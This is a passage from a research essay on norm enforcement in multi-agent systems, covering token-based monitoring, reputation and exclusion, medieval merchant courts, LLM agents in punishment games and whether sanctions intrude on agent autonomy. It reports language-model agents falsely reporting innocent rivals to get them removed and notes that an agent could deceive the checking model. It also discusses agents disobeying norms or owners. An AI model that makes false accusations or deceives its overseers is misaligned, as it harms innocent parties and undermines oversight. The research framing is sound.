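Alechina and colleagues simulated the accidental version with two tokens per agent, a threshold of five and a fifth of posts bad. They measured how far the distribution of tokens among agents moved from the one the theory predicts. With 1,000 agents, the distance stayed below 0.005 over a million posts. With 100 agents, it stayed below 0.05, which they consider probably tolerable. When they started from the most unequal distribution possible, the distribution came close to the predicted one after about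 five rounds per agent. They also tried taking one token from each of five agents instead of five tokens from one. The distribution was again stable, though more agents had no tokens.

These simulations show that tokens keep circulating, but the agents followed the threshold rule automatically, so the results are not evidence that agents would choose to monitor.

### What the agents still have to share

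The scheme removes the central monitor but still needs some shared infrastructure. Agents must sign their posts in a way that others can verify. Somebody has to keep a list of members, record how many tokens each has, make the random draws and count the bad posts.

Alechina and colleagues show how the agents could do all of this together. Each agent announces its payments publicly and keeps the accounts for everyone, so all the agents have a complete view of the payments, although only one needs to read any given post. For the random draws, they use an existing procedure that gives no participant a reason to cheat. The agents compare their accounts, and the system stops if two disagree. This removes the profit from lying about a balance, but it also lets one malicious agent shut the site down. To prevent this, the agents could use methods from distributed computing that reach agreement as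 long as fewer than a third of the participants are malicious, or regardless of how many are malicious if cryptographic signatures are available.

New members start with no tokens. Before they can post, they have to check posts or happen to receive a token from another member's payment. This works like Friedman and Resnick's dues for newcomers, and it means an agent gains nothing by spending its tokens and returning under a new name.

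Two agents might also collude by having one submit a bad post so that the other can find it and collect the reward. Random selection protects against this because the accomplice might not be chosen as the monitor, and either agent might have to pay the reward for someone else's find.

The scheme covers only a narrow class of norms. A monitor must be able to judge each post in isolation, and it must have evidence of any violation that others can verify almost instantly. A duty to deliver goods of reasonable quality would fail both conditions. Alechina and colleagues leave rules about sequences of actions to later work.

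### Reputation and exclusion

Under social control, agents have a reason to monitor one another even without being paid, because an agent that avoids a known liar benefits whatever the others do.

L.I.A.R., Muller and Vercouter's model of social control, leaves monitoring and punishment to the agents. Each agent records the messages it observes as social commitments, which make the sender answerable for what it has said. The agent then judges for itself whether the sender has kept to the norms, and lowers the sender's reputation if not. Agent 4's claim about the Méliès, for instance, would be a commitment, and Agent 4 would commit a violation by contradicting it. Muller and Vercouter report that, in tests on a peer-to-peer network, agents computed reputations quickly and precisely enough to identify and isolate harmful agents.

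A bad reputation with one agent does little harm to a cheat that can find plenty of other partners. Exclusion has more effect if agents also control access to one another. Perreau de Pinninck Bas (2010), in *Decentralised Enforcement in Multiagent Networks*, studies networks where an agent can reach a stranger only through a chain of acquaintances. It asks its neighbours whom they know, then asks those agents, and continues until it finds a partner. An agent that wants to enforce the norms can do four things:

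- avoiding: it refuses to deal with an agent that it knows has violated a norm;
- blocking: it gives a known violator no introductions;
- protecting: it doesn't introduce others to a known violator;
- informing: after a violation against it, it tells the agents along the chain that connected it to the violator.

A victim who informs on a violator can prove the accusation to the agents in the chain, because they have already passed on the violator's message in encrypted form. The victim sends them the readable text, and they encrypt it again with the victim's public key. If the result matches the message they passed on, the accusation is true. Agents outside the chain cannot verify it, so the victim has no reason to tell them.

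These measures limit the number of violations. If agents only take the measure of avoiding known violators, each pair of agents can have at most one deal that violates a norm, so the maximum for n agents is n(n − 1)/2. If every agent takes all four measures, a violator can cheat at most once through each of its neighbours, so the maximum is twice the number of links in the network. For 100 agents with 500 links, the first limit is 4,950 violations and the second is 1,000. Combining avoidance with only one other measure doesn't lower the first limit, because a violator can choose its victims in an order that gets round the added measure.

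Perreau de Pinninck Bas also ran 552,960 simulations in which only some agents enforced the norms, and measured how many violations each violator committed per round. Each simulation had 10 to 200 agents and lasted 10 to 200 rounds. Raising the share of enforcers from 10 to 50 per cent reduced the violation rate by about 18 percentage points. Protecting reduced it by 7.4 points, blocking by 3.1 and informing by only 0.3.

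In simulations with more rounds than agents, informing slightly increased violations. An agent that reported a violation revealed that it was an enforcer, so violators cheated others instead. Informing therefore protected the informers more than it protected the network. This gives agents a selfish reason to inform, but the institution gains nothing if violators only move on to weaker victims.

The limits also depend on enough agents taking part. *Friends No More*, an earlier study by Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, found that agents could not always exclude a violator completely, although exclusion substantially reduced the number of victims. The 2010 study deliberately leaves open why agents would enforce norms at all. Avoiding a cheat is in an agent's own interest, but refusing to introduce the cheat to others mostly benefits strangers.

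### Leaving punishment to others

When punishing others lowers an agent's own payoff, each agent does best by leaving it to the rest. *Coexistence of Social Norms based on In- and Out-group Interactions* (2007) notes that in a well-known simulation by Robert Axelrod, agents are reluctant to punish because they lose something by it and gain nothing. But the paper also describes an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher in which people with no stake in a game paid to punish players who had cheated a cooperative partner. It concludes that punishment sustains a norm only if the punisher loses much less than the one being punished.

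Competition can give agents a motive they otherwise lack to report violations, since an agent gains when a rival is expelled. But it gains just as much when the rival is innocent. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this with language-model agents that competed to market products on social media, to give users better chatbot answers or to catch fish from a shared lake. Half the agents in each group were well behaved. The other half ran on models either instructed to compete aggressively or trained on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure computer code. Any agent could report another for violating the rules, and at first every reported agent was removed.

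In the marketing and chatbot groups, the models trained on harmful material often reported rivals that had done nothing wrong, although nobody had trained or told them to. Well-behaved agents were removed almost as fast as violators. In the fishing groups, the same models' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to the agents' interests. Overfishing harms everyone who uses the lake, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real offender, whereas in the other two settings an agent benefits equally from the removal of any rival.

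Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of handling reports. The table shows the results for the models trained on harmful material. A score of 1 means the system removed violators no more accurately than chance, and a higher score means it was better at telling violators from compliant agents.

| How the system handles a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the target at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
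| Checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checks it, and removes the reporter if it is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weights reports by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Does the same, with rising penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters did worse than chance in the chatbot groups because it also expelled honest agents that had made a mistake. The last method was the most dependable. Across all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, it came first or second in 11. It gives each agent a reliability score

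ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is the number of its reports that proved true, f is the number that proved false, and k sets the size of the penalty. A new agent starts at 0.67. With k = 3, an agent with five true and five false reports has a score of 0.13. If each false report counted the same as a true one, its score would be 0.54, so it could offset false reports with true ones indefinitely.

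The system checks an accused agent only when the scores of the agents reporting it add up to at least 0.67. One report from a new agent is enough, but it takes six from agents with a score of 0.13. Unreliable agents can still trigger a check together, but they can't get an agent removed unless the checker makes a mistake.

The agents in these experiments only do the reporting. A central program, a small language model, decides whether each report it examines is true, and Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could try to deceive it. The set of agents was also fixed from the start. In an open system, an agent with a low score could return under a new name with a score of 0.67.

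### A central judge and private punishment

Medieval merchants used a similar division of work. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, model the private judges who settled disputes at the Champagne fairs. The judges had no power to seize a merchant's goods. In the model, traders meet a new partner each time and proceed as follows:

1. Before trading, each can pay the judge to find out whether the other owes damages from an earlier case.
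2. They trade, and either can cheat.
3. A trader who paid for the enquiry can, for a further fee, bring a complaint. The judge awards damages if the complainant was honest and the other cheated.
4. The cheat decides whether to pay. If it refuses, the judge records the debt.

The only punishment for a trader with an unpaid debt on record is that nobody deals honestly with it. Suppose an honest trade is worth 1 to each party, and a trader who cheats gets 2 but then owes damages of 1.5. An enquiry costs 0.1, so an honest trade nets 0.9, and a trader values each future trade at 0.9 times the one before it. Keeping a clean record is then worth 0.9 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1, which is more than the damages, so a trader who cheats will pay them. After paying, it has 0.5, less than it would have earned honestly.

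The rules also prevent traders from leaving the enquiries to others. A trader who doesn't enquire cannot complain, so its partner can cheat it without being punished. If a complaint costs less than the damages, victims have a reason to complain, and their complaints add to the record that everybody uses.

The judge needs to hear about a trade only when somebody complains, and it keeps a list of unpaid debts rather than a history of the market. The arrangement still needs a central record, an honest judge and traders who cannot easily change their names.

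Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What Is Law?*, give the centre an even smaller role. Their model has a seller and two buyers, who may disagree about what counts as a breach of contract. Suppose the seller gains 10 euros by supplying inferior goods and loses 6 for each buyer who stops dealing with it. The seller is then deterred only if both buyers boycott it, and they will often fail to act together if each uses its own definition of a breach. A central institution solves this by publishing one judgement that both can follow.

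A buyer that the seller has treated well must then give up a good supplier to help another buyer. In the model, it may do so because it expects to need the other buyer's support later, and refusing now would end the cooperation. This works only if the common standard is close enough to each buyer's own view of a fair deal, because buyers that rarely agree with the judgements have little reason to keep joining boycotts.

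### Choosing a group that punishes

These models assume that agents calculate what punishment is worth to them. Language-model agents may not, and researchers have begun to test whether they will join a group that punishes free-riders and pay for the punishment. Human subjects do both, and *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a 2006 study by Gürerk and colleagues in which people moved voluntarily to groups with sanctions.

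Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated that experiment with seven agents running on the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or one without. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and the members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, each member could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards or punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the target. The agents could not talk to one another, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

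If all seven agents are in one group, a member that contributes nothing keeps 20 tokens and gives up a return of about 4.6, for a net gain of about 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, more than it gained. If one of the six leaves the punishing to the others, the free-rider loses only 15, slightly less than it gained.

The table compares the models with the human subjects. The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

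| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
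| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models contributed less, and o1-mini often justified contributing nothing on the grounds that this maximised its own payoff. Joining the group with sanctions did not guarantee cooperation. Agents running on o3-mini at medium effort always joined it but contributed only about half their tokens. GPT-4o's agents almost always joined it and hardly ever punished anyone, yet none of them was a free-rider. The model's general tendencies probably explain their cooperation better than fear of punishment does, although the possibility of punishment may have had some effect. Runs with no sanctions available would help to separate the two effects.

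Punishment could also do more harm than good. Agents running o3-mini at high effort earned 37 tokens a round. At their average contribution, they would have earned about 47.5 without punishment, and they would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished. This result comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues collected their data in early 2025, and developers have since replaced all these models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

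Later experiments change who can punish and how. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* adds managers, elections and different degrees of openness about punishments. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) sets up a marketplace in which agents can pay to punish cheats or leave that to others. It also adapts Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' governance graph to this marketplace.

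Some models may not respond to punishment because they don't adjust to what happens in the game. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared people with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a similar ten-round contribution game. People contributed less as the game went on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Even when Teo told the models which round was the last, they did not free-ride in it, though doing so would have had no consequences. An agent like this may cooperate reliably, but if it started out as a free-rider, its peers could spend tokens punishing it round after round without changing its behaviour.

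## Does the power to sanction intrude on an agent's autonomy?

A boycott by other agents puts pressure on a cheat, and so does a fine from an institution. Critics of institutional supervision nevertheless distinguish between the two. Grizard and colleagues, for example, reject fines but accept exclusion from the network. Whether this distinction is justified depends on what autonomy means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

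### What autonomy can mean

Researchers had not agreed on a definition of autonomy, so *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems* (Carabelea, Boissier and Florea, 2004) classified the existing ones. It treats autonomy as a relation. According to *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015), the 2004 paper defines one agent as autonomous with respect to another, for a given function in a given context, if the other does not impose the first agent's behaviour regarding that function. For example, a courier's agent may choose its own route but have no control over the price.

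The classification covers five things that might impose an agent's behaviour:

- its user, if it cannot act without the user's approval;
- other agents, if it cannot refuse their requests;
- norms, if it cannot break them;
- its environment, if outside events dictate how it reacts;
- its own design, if it has only one possible behaviour.

An argument about sanctions might seem to concern only the relation to norms. In practice, people who make it move between three meanings of autonomy:

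- Control over code means that nobody else reads or changes the agent's program or the information it stores.
- Range of actions means how much the agent is able to do. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, propose a view of this kind, in which an agent's autonomy is the set of algorithms it can carry out.
- Freedom to disobey means that the agent can decide for itself whether to follow a norm.

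*Deliberative Normative Agents* (Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues, 2000) presents a design for an agent that is free to disobey. Its norms are explicit statements that it can learn from others, adopt and pass on. An adopted norm works as a goal about the agent's own reasoning and influences which aims it forms and which plans it selects. Other considerations can outweigh the norm, and the paper argues that intelligent violations can be useful. More recently, *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues) also requires that an agent be able to violate a norm knowingly, understanding the consequences.

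An agent of this design treats a fine as one more fact to reason about. If a courier's agent faces a fine of 20 euros for a late parcel, it can weigh the fine against the value of delivering urgent medicine first. It could not make this comparison if the institution blocked the detour, or if its programmer had made it unable to deliver late.

Grizard and colleagues use "autonomy" in more than one of these senses. They recommend norms because an agent can reason about a norm and decide to violate it, so here autonomy means freedom to disobey. When they call their controllers non-intrusive, they mean control over code. When they reject fines, they seem to mean freedom from pressure.

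### The argument against fines

Their reasons for preferring reputation to fines take up only a few lines, which amount to this argument:

1. A fine needs some means of making the agent pay, or at least a physical means of pressure on it.
2. Such a means contradicts the agent's autonomy.
3. Reputation consists of values that other agents hold, so it lies outside the agent whose reputation it is.
4. Sanctions that work through reputation therefore do not intrude on the agent.

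They leave the last step partly implicit, but they do describe the control in their network as completely non-intrusive.

The first premise fails where a market holds a deposit, because the market can then collect the fine whichever platform the seller's agent runs on. The design by Grizard and colleagues could accommodate this. Their notation for a rule includes a reward and a penalty. They use changes in reputation for both, but the penalty could equally be a deduction from a deposit.

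The market still pressures sellers to pay the deposit by refusing to deal with those that don't, but a boycott exerts the same pressure. Even without a deposit, an institution can let a violator choose between paying a fine and leaving. The judges in the model of the Champagne fairs collected damages this way, because a merchant who didn't pay lost his trading partners. A fine backed only by exclusion is milder than exclusion alone because it gives the violator a way to stay.

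The second premise, that a means of pressure contradicts autonomy, is false under all three meanings above. A fine taken from a deposit does not change the agent's code. The forbidden action remains available, and the agent can still decide to take it. If autonomy instead excludes all pressure, then reputational sanctions contradict it too, since Grizard and colleagues themselves describe them as "social constraints on the agents".

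Reputation and deposits both lie outside the agent, so location cannot explain why losing a deposit would intrude on its autonomy and losing reputation would not. A better defence of reputation starts from the other agents' freedom. In a market where nobody owes anybody a deal, a neighbour that stops dealing with a cheat only withholds its own help, whereas a fine takes something that belongs to the cheat.

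It is harder to find in the file-sharing network, where the rule on forwarding searches entitles a trustworthy agent to its neighbours' help until its reputation falls too far. The penalty takes away something the rule had granted, much as a fine does. The controllers also calculate reputations using fixed amounts for each violation, so a reputation is not simply the sum of private opinions.

Exclusion can also cost far more than a fine. If a seller earns 2 euros a parcel and sends 50 parcels a week, a 100-euro fine costs it one week's earnings, while exclusion costs it that much every week until it finds other customers. In the experiment with the overlay, exclusion was permanent. An agent offered the choice would usually prefer to pay the fine.

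### Whether watching is harmless

Grizard and colleagues defend the observation of messages partly by arguing that communications are public, and cite Munindar Singh's work on languages for agents. Singh was writing about what messages mean, and argued that whether an agent has kept its word should depend on what others can observe, not on the agent's private beliefs. His argument does not imply that a third party may read every message.

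Searches in a file-sharing network reveal what users want to read, watch or hear. The paper suggests that internet providers could host the controllers, which would give each provider a record of its customers' interests. Messages can also reveal a program's internal state. If an agent raises its bids in regular steps and always stops at 500 euros, an observer can work out its limit without seeing its code. The planned system for conventions would disclose still more, because each agent would send its preferences to its controller, which would pass them to the neighbours' controllers.

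Much of this disclosure is avoidable. To check that an agent has forwarded a search, a controller needs the search's identifier, the limit on how far it may travel, and the list of recipients, but not the name of the file. The agents could encrypt the name for one another and leave the rest readable. An institution can thus reduce the loss of privacy by collecting only what its rules require, but this loss is separate from the sanction and occurs whether the sanction is a fine or a bad reputation.

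### Five measures compared

Whether a measure intrudes on an agent's autonomy depends on which of the three meanings of autonomy is used. The table compares five things an institution might do to a seller's agent in an online market.

| Measure | Control over code | Range of actions | Freedom to disobey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a message | Unaffected | Loses one action at one moment | Lost for that norm |
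| Fine from a deposit | Unaffected | Smaller only if the agent runs short of money | Kept, at a price |
| Exclusion | Unaffected | Loses every action in that market | Kept until exclusion |
| Compulsory code inspection | Secrecy lost, code unchanged | Unaffected | Kept, unless inspectors reject agents that can disobey |
| Forced modification | Lost | Depends on the change | Lost if the change makes the agent obey |

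If "non-intrusive" means only that an institution does not constrain an agent's internal implementation, then blocking a message is non-intrusive, because a governor that discards a bid does not change the bidder's code. Under this definition, even an institution that discarded every message an agent sent would be non-intrusive. The definition helps engineers who need to know whether they can supervise a program without rewriting it. But it is too narrow to show that a sanction respects an agent's freedom to act, and it gives no reason to prefer reputation to fines.

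Another weakness of the definition is that, as worded, it allows compulsory inspection, since reading an agent's code does not constrain how anyone writes it. Yet inspection would expose the highest price a buyer is willing to pay, and Grizard and colleagues themselves treat agents as black boxes whose internal workings nobody can observe. Control over code has to include secrecy to cover what most owners would object to.

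Forced modification is the clearest intrusion, but the boundary between modifying an agent and sending it a message is uncertain when the agent runs on a language model. The institution in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market experiment added notices to the firms' prompts before each round. A prompt partly determines a model's behaviour, so writing to it directly resembles changing the program. If the institution sends the notice to the owner's software, which decides whether to add it to the prompt, the notice is an ordinary message.

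Freedom to disobey counts most heavily against blocking. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that institutions are tempted to replace norms with blocks when activities move online, because constraining people is easier there. They argue that removing the possibility of violation can infringe people's basic rights and make society less safe. Their proposal keeps sanctions but varies the response according to why an agent broke the norm:

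- A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time. This is direct disobedience, and the institution fines it.
- A taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. This is a justified exception, and the institution waives the fine.
- Activists post images for breast cancer awareness on a platform that bans nudity, and accept being banned, because they want the rule to change. This is civil disobedience. The institution applies the sanction and also records the protest as a reason to review the rule.
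- A car always exceeds the limit because its rich owner wants to show that fines don't matter to him. Slavkovik and colleagues call this trolling. The institution sanctions it and disregards it when it considers reforms.

The proposal gives agents more freedom than a fixed fine does, but they must give reasons, and a dishonest agent could invent an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues say that a justification must rest on some part of the process that led to the decision. To check this, an institution might demand the agent's records of its reasoning, which would reduce the agent's control over its code. Where outside evidence exists, such as the hospital's admission record, the institution could use that instead and avoid the conflict.

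### Restricting some actions

In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues tested whether a system works better when an institution restricts some of its agents' actions but leaves others open. Like Grizard and colleagues, they treat agents as programs that nobody can look inside, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a sanction works only on an agent that cares about it, and that an institution cannot know how much an unknown agent cares. They therefore prefer to block actions rather than punish them.

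Their governing program observes the whole system and decides at each step which actions each agent may choose. It learns by trial and error, with a reward when the system reaches its objective. They measure its control over an agent by the degree of restriction:

ρ = 1 − (number of allowed actions ÷ number of all actions)

With ten possible actions, ρ is 0 if the agent may choose any of them, 0.5 if it may choose five and 0.9 if it has only one left.

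In the test, agents sit in a circle and each plays a card at every step. The goal is for all of them to play the same card, but each agent sees only its own card and those of its two neighbours. The governing program is rewarded only when all the cards match. Oesterle and colleagues compared three arrangements. They ran each one ten times at each of four problem sizes, with five million steps per run.

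| Problem | No governing program | "Full control" | Partial restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 3 cards | Good but imperfect | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| 10 agents, 5 cards | Some success | Good | Good |
| 15 agents, 7 cards | No success | About half as good as partial restriction | Best |
| 20 agents, 10 cards | No success | No success | All cards matched in over 15 to 20% of steps in four of the ten runs |

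Oesterle and colleagues conclude that restricting some actions works better than either full control or no control. In the largest problem, the governing program left the agents about half of their options, although its reward gave it no incentive to leave them any. They attribute this to the agents' local knowledge. The program could observe the whole circle but had no information about how to reach agreement, while each agent could detect when it matched its neighbours.

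The comparison with full control is weaker than it appears, because under "full control" the governing program could also leave several cards open, and with 15 agents it did. The degree of restriction was roughly the same in both arrangements, but the rewards the agents learned from were different. Under partial restriction, an agent received a reward for matching its two neighbours, whereas under "full control" it received one only when the whole circle matched. The result is therefore better evidence for giving agents useful local feedback than for leaving them choices. A program that dictated every card and could also learn from local matches might have done better than either arrangement.

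The comparison with no governing program is fairer because the agents had the same local reward in both cases. But even in that comparison, a degree of restriction of 0.5 is also what the program's random starting rules produce. Runs in which the restrictions stayed random would show how much of the benefit came from learning which actions to block.

The experiment supports leaving agents some choices only because doing so helped the system, so it gives no reason to respect choices that don't help. The agents and the governing program also had nearly the same goal, unlike a cheat and a market. When Oesterle and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each restriction from the program's reward, the program dropped nearly all restrictions early and often failed to find a solution. An institution that values its agents' freedom for its own sake may have to accept worse results.

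### The program's autonomy and its owner's

If a software agent selling goods is fined 20 euros from its deposit, its owner loses the money, because the program has none. Noriega and colleagues hold that agents act autonomously towards one another but derive this autonomy from the principals they represent. On this view, a sanction puts pressure on a person or firm, and the program only calculates its effect.

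An agent's developer or owner likewise chooses how free it is to disobey. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. If a purchase breaks a market's rules, an owner who approved it is fined for their own decision, while an owner who only observed is fined for the program's. The owner can still respond by giving the agent less autonomy.

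Some owners also keep the power to take over from their agents. Boissier and colleagues call an arrangement adjustable autonomy when only the human operator can change how much the agent decides. They distinguish this from arrangements in which the agent, or both of them, can make that change. An institution that forces a change to the program makes part of that decision for the owner, and compulsory inspection exposes the owner's business secrets. Both measures intrude on the owner's interests, whether or not the program has any.

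A program's choices can conflict with its owner's wishes. In one example from Slavkovik and colleagues, a household robot with a low battery ignores its owner's request for a third beer and goes to recharge. The owner complains to the manufacturer and claims a refund. In another, a robot guide dog refuses a command to cross the road because a car is running a red light. Here the freedom to disobey protects the owner, who might reasonably pay for it. None of these sources argues that a fine wrongs the program itself. The claim that sanctions intrude on autonomy is easiest to defend when it concerns the people behind the agents.

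### Threats, offers and unchecked power

Philosophers have long discussed when pressure counts as coercion, and their distinctions apply fairly directly to owners. Robert Nozick (1969), in *Coercion*, separates threats from offers. A threat makes the recipient worse off than in the normal or expected course of events if he refuses, while an offer makes him better off if he accepts. The expected course can be what usually happens or what morality requires. Where the two differ, Nozick suggests using whichever the recipient prefers.

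A market that requires a deposit from a new seller is making an offer, if it doesn't owe the seller access. If it suddenly demands the deposit from a seller who has traded there for years, it is making a threat. Announcing a fine is also a threat, because the seller would otherwise keep its money. So is announcing exclusion in the file-sharing network, where a trustworthy agent can expect its neighbours to forward its searches. Nozick's test therefore separates terms of entry from penalties, but it doesn't separate fines from exclusion based on reputation.

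A threat can be justified, and it need not coerce everyone who hears it. For Nozick, a threat coerces someone only if it is at least part of the reason they hold back. A fine for swapping the fish therefore does not coerce an honest seller who would never swap it.

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. To illustrate an inadequate range of options, he imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food, whose only choices are trivial ones, such as whether to eat now or later.

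Raz's example shows a weakness in the degree of restriction, which counts every action equally. Blocking the one message in ten that accepts a deal may cost an owner a month's income, even though blocking the nine trivial ones might cost nothing. By Raz's standard, a fine of 20 euros barely changes a seller's options, and a block on selling rotten fish removes no option of value. Exclusion from the only market for the owner's goods does more harm than either.

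Coercion also violates independence, because it subjects one person's will to another's. Raz nevertheless accepts that a state can coerce people without insulting their autonomy if they have adequate rights of political participation and the state acts out of concern for everyone's autonomy. A market's rules come closer to meeting the condition of political participation when sellers vote on them than when the owner alone decides.

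Philip Pettit (1997) holds in *Republicanism* that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in his choices at will, even if they never use it. A slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because he depends on the master staying kind. But interference need not dominate people if the law controls it and makes it follow their common interests.

Suppose a market's terms let the owner confiscate any seller's deposit for any reason. The owner has never done so in ten years, but every seller still has reason to avoid displeasing the owner. In a second market, sellers pay fines every week under published rules, but they can see the evidence and appeal to somebody the owner does not control. On Pettit's account, the first market is the greater threat to freedom, although the second would seem worse if we only counted sanctions.

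Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' institution met part of this standard. It published its penalties and logged every decision, but the firms had no say in the penalties and could not contest a case. The overlay has a similar gap. Whoever runs the controllers could quietly lower an agent's reputation, which can be harder to notice than a financial penalty, and the design includes no procedure for disputing it.

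### Consent and the cost of leaving

Defenders of institutions can reply that agents join voluntarily. An owner who reads the rules, pays the deposit and sends in an agent has agreed to the fines. In Lopes Cardoso's simulated contracts, agents could even refuse to sign if the fines were too high. Such consent answers much of the objection, because accepting a penalty in advance is one way to exercise autonomy, and it lets a seller make a promise that buyers can believe.

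Consent covers only what the owner could know when giving it. Oesterle and colleagues' governing program can change its restrictions after every step, so an owner who joined would agree to a procedure rather than to particular rules. The same applies to a market that adjusts its fines by trial and error. Owners could reasonably ask for limits on the changes, such as a maximum fine or a notice period.

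Consent also needs a realistic alternative. David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), rejected the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared it to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A firm that makes nearly all its sales through one market has better options than Hume's passenger, but its signing the market's terms is still weak evidence that it finds them acceptable.

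When leaving a market is expensive, the market can deter cheats, but it can also impose unjust fines on honest sellers. A seller that can leave cheaply is hard to deter, as happens when new identities are cheap. But a seller that would lose 5,000 euros by leaving will put up with an unjust fine of 1,000 euros.

An institution can reduce this hold without giving up its sanctions. It can return deposits promptly to sellers that leave with no cases against them, and let them take proof of a good record to another market. A cheat would gain nothing from either measure. These measures don't help where no other market exists, so protection there has to come from limits on the institution's power, such as published penalties and an independent appeal.
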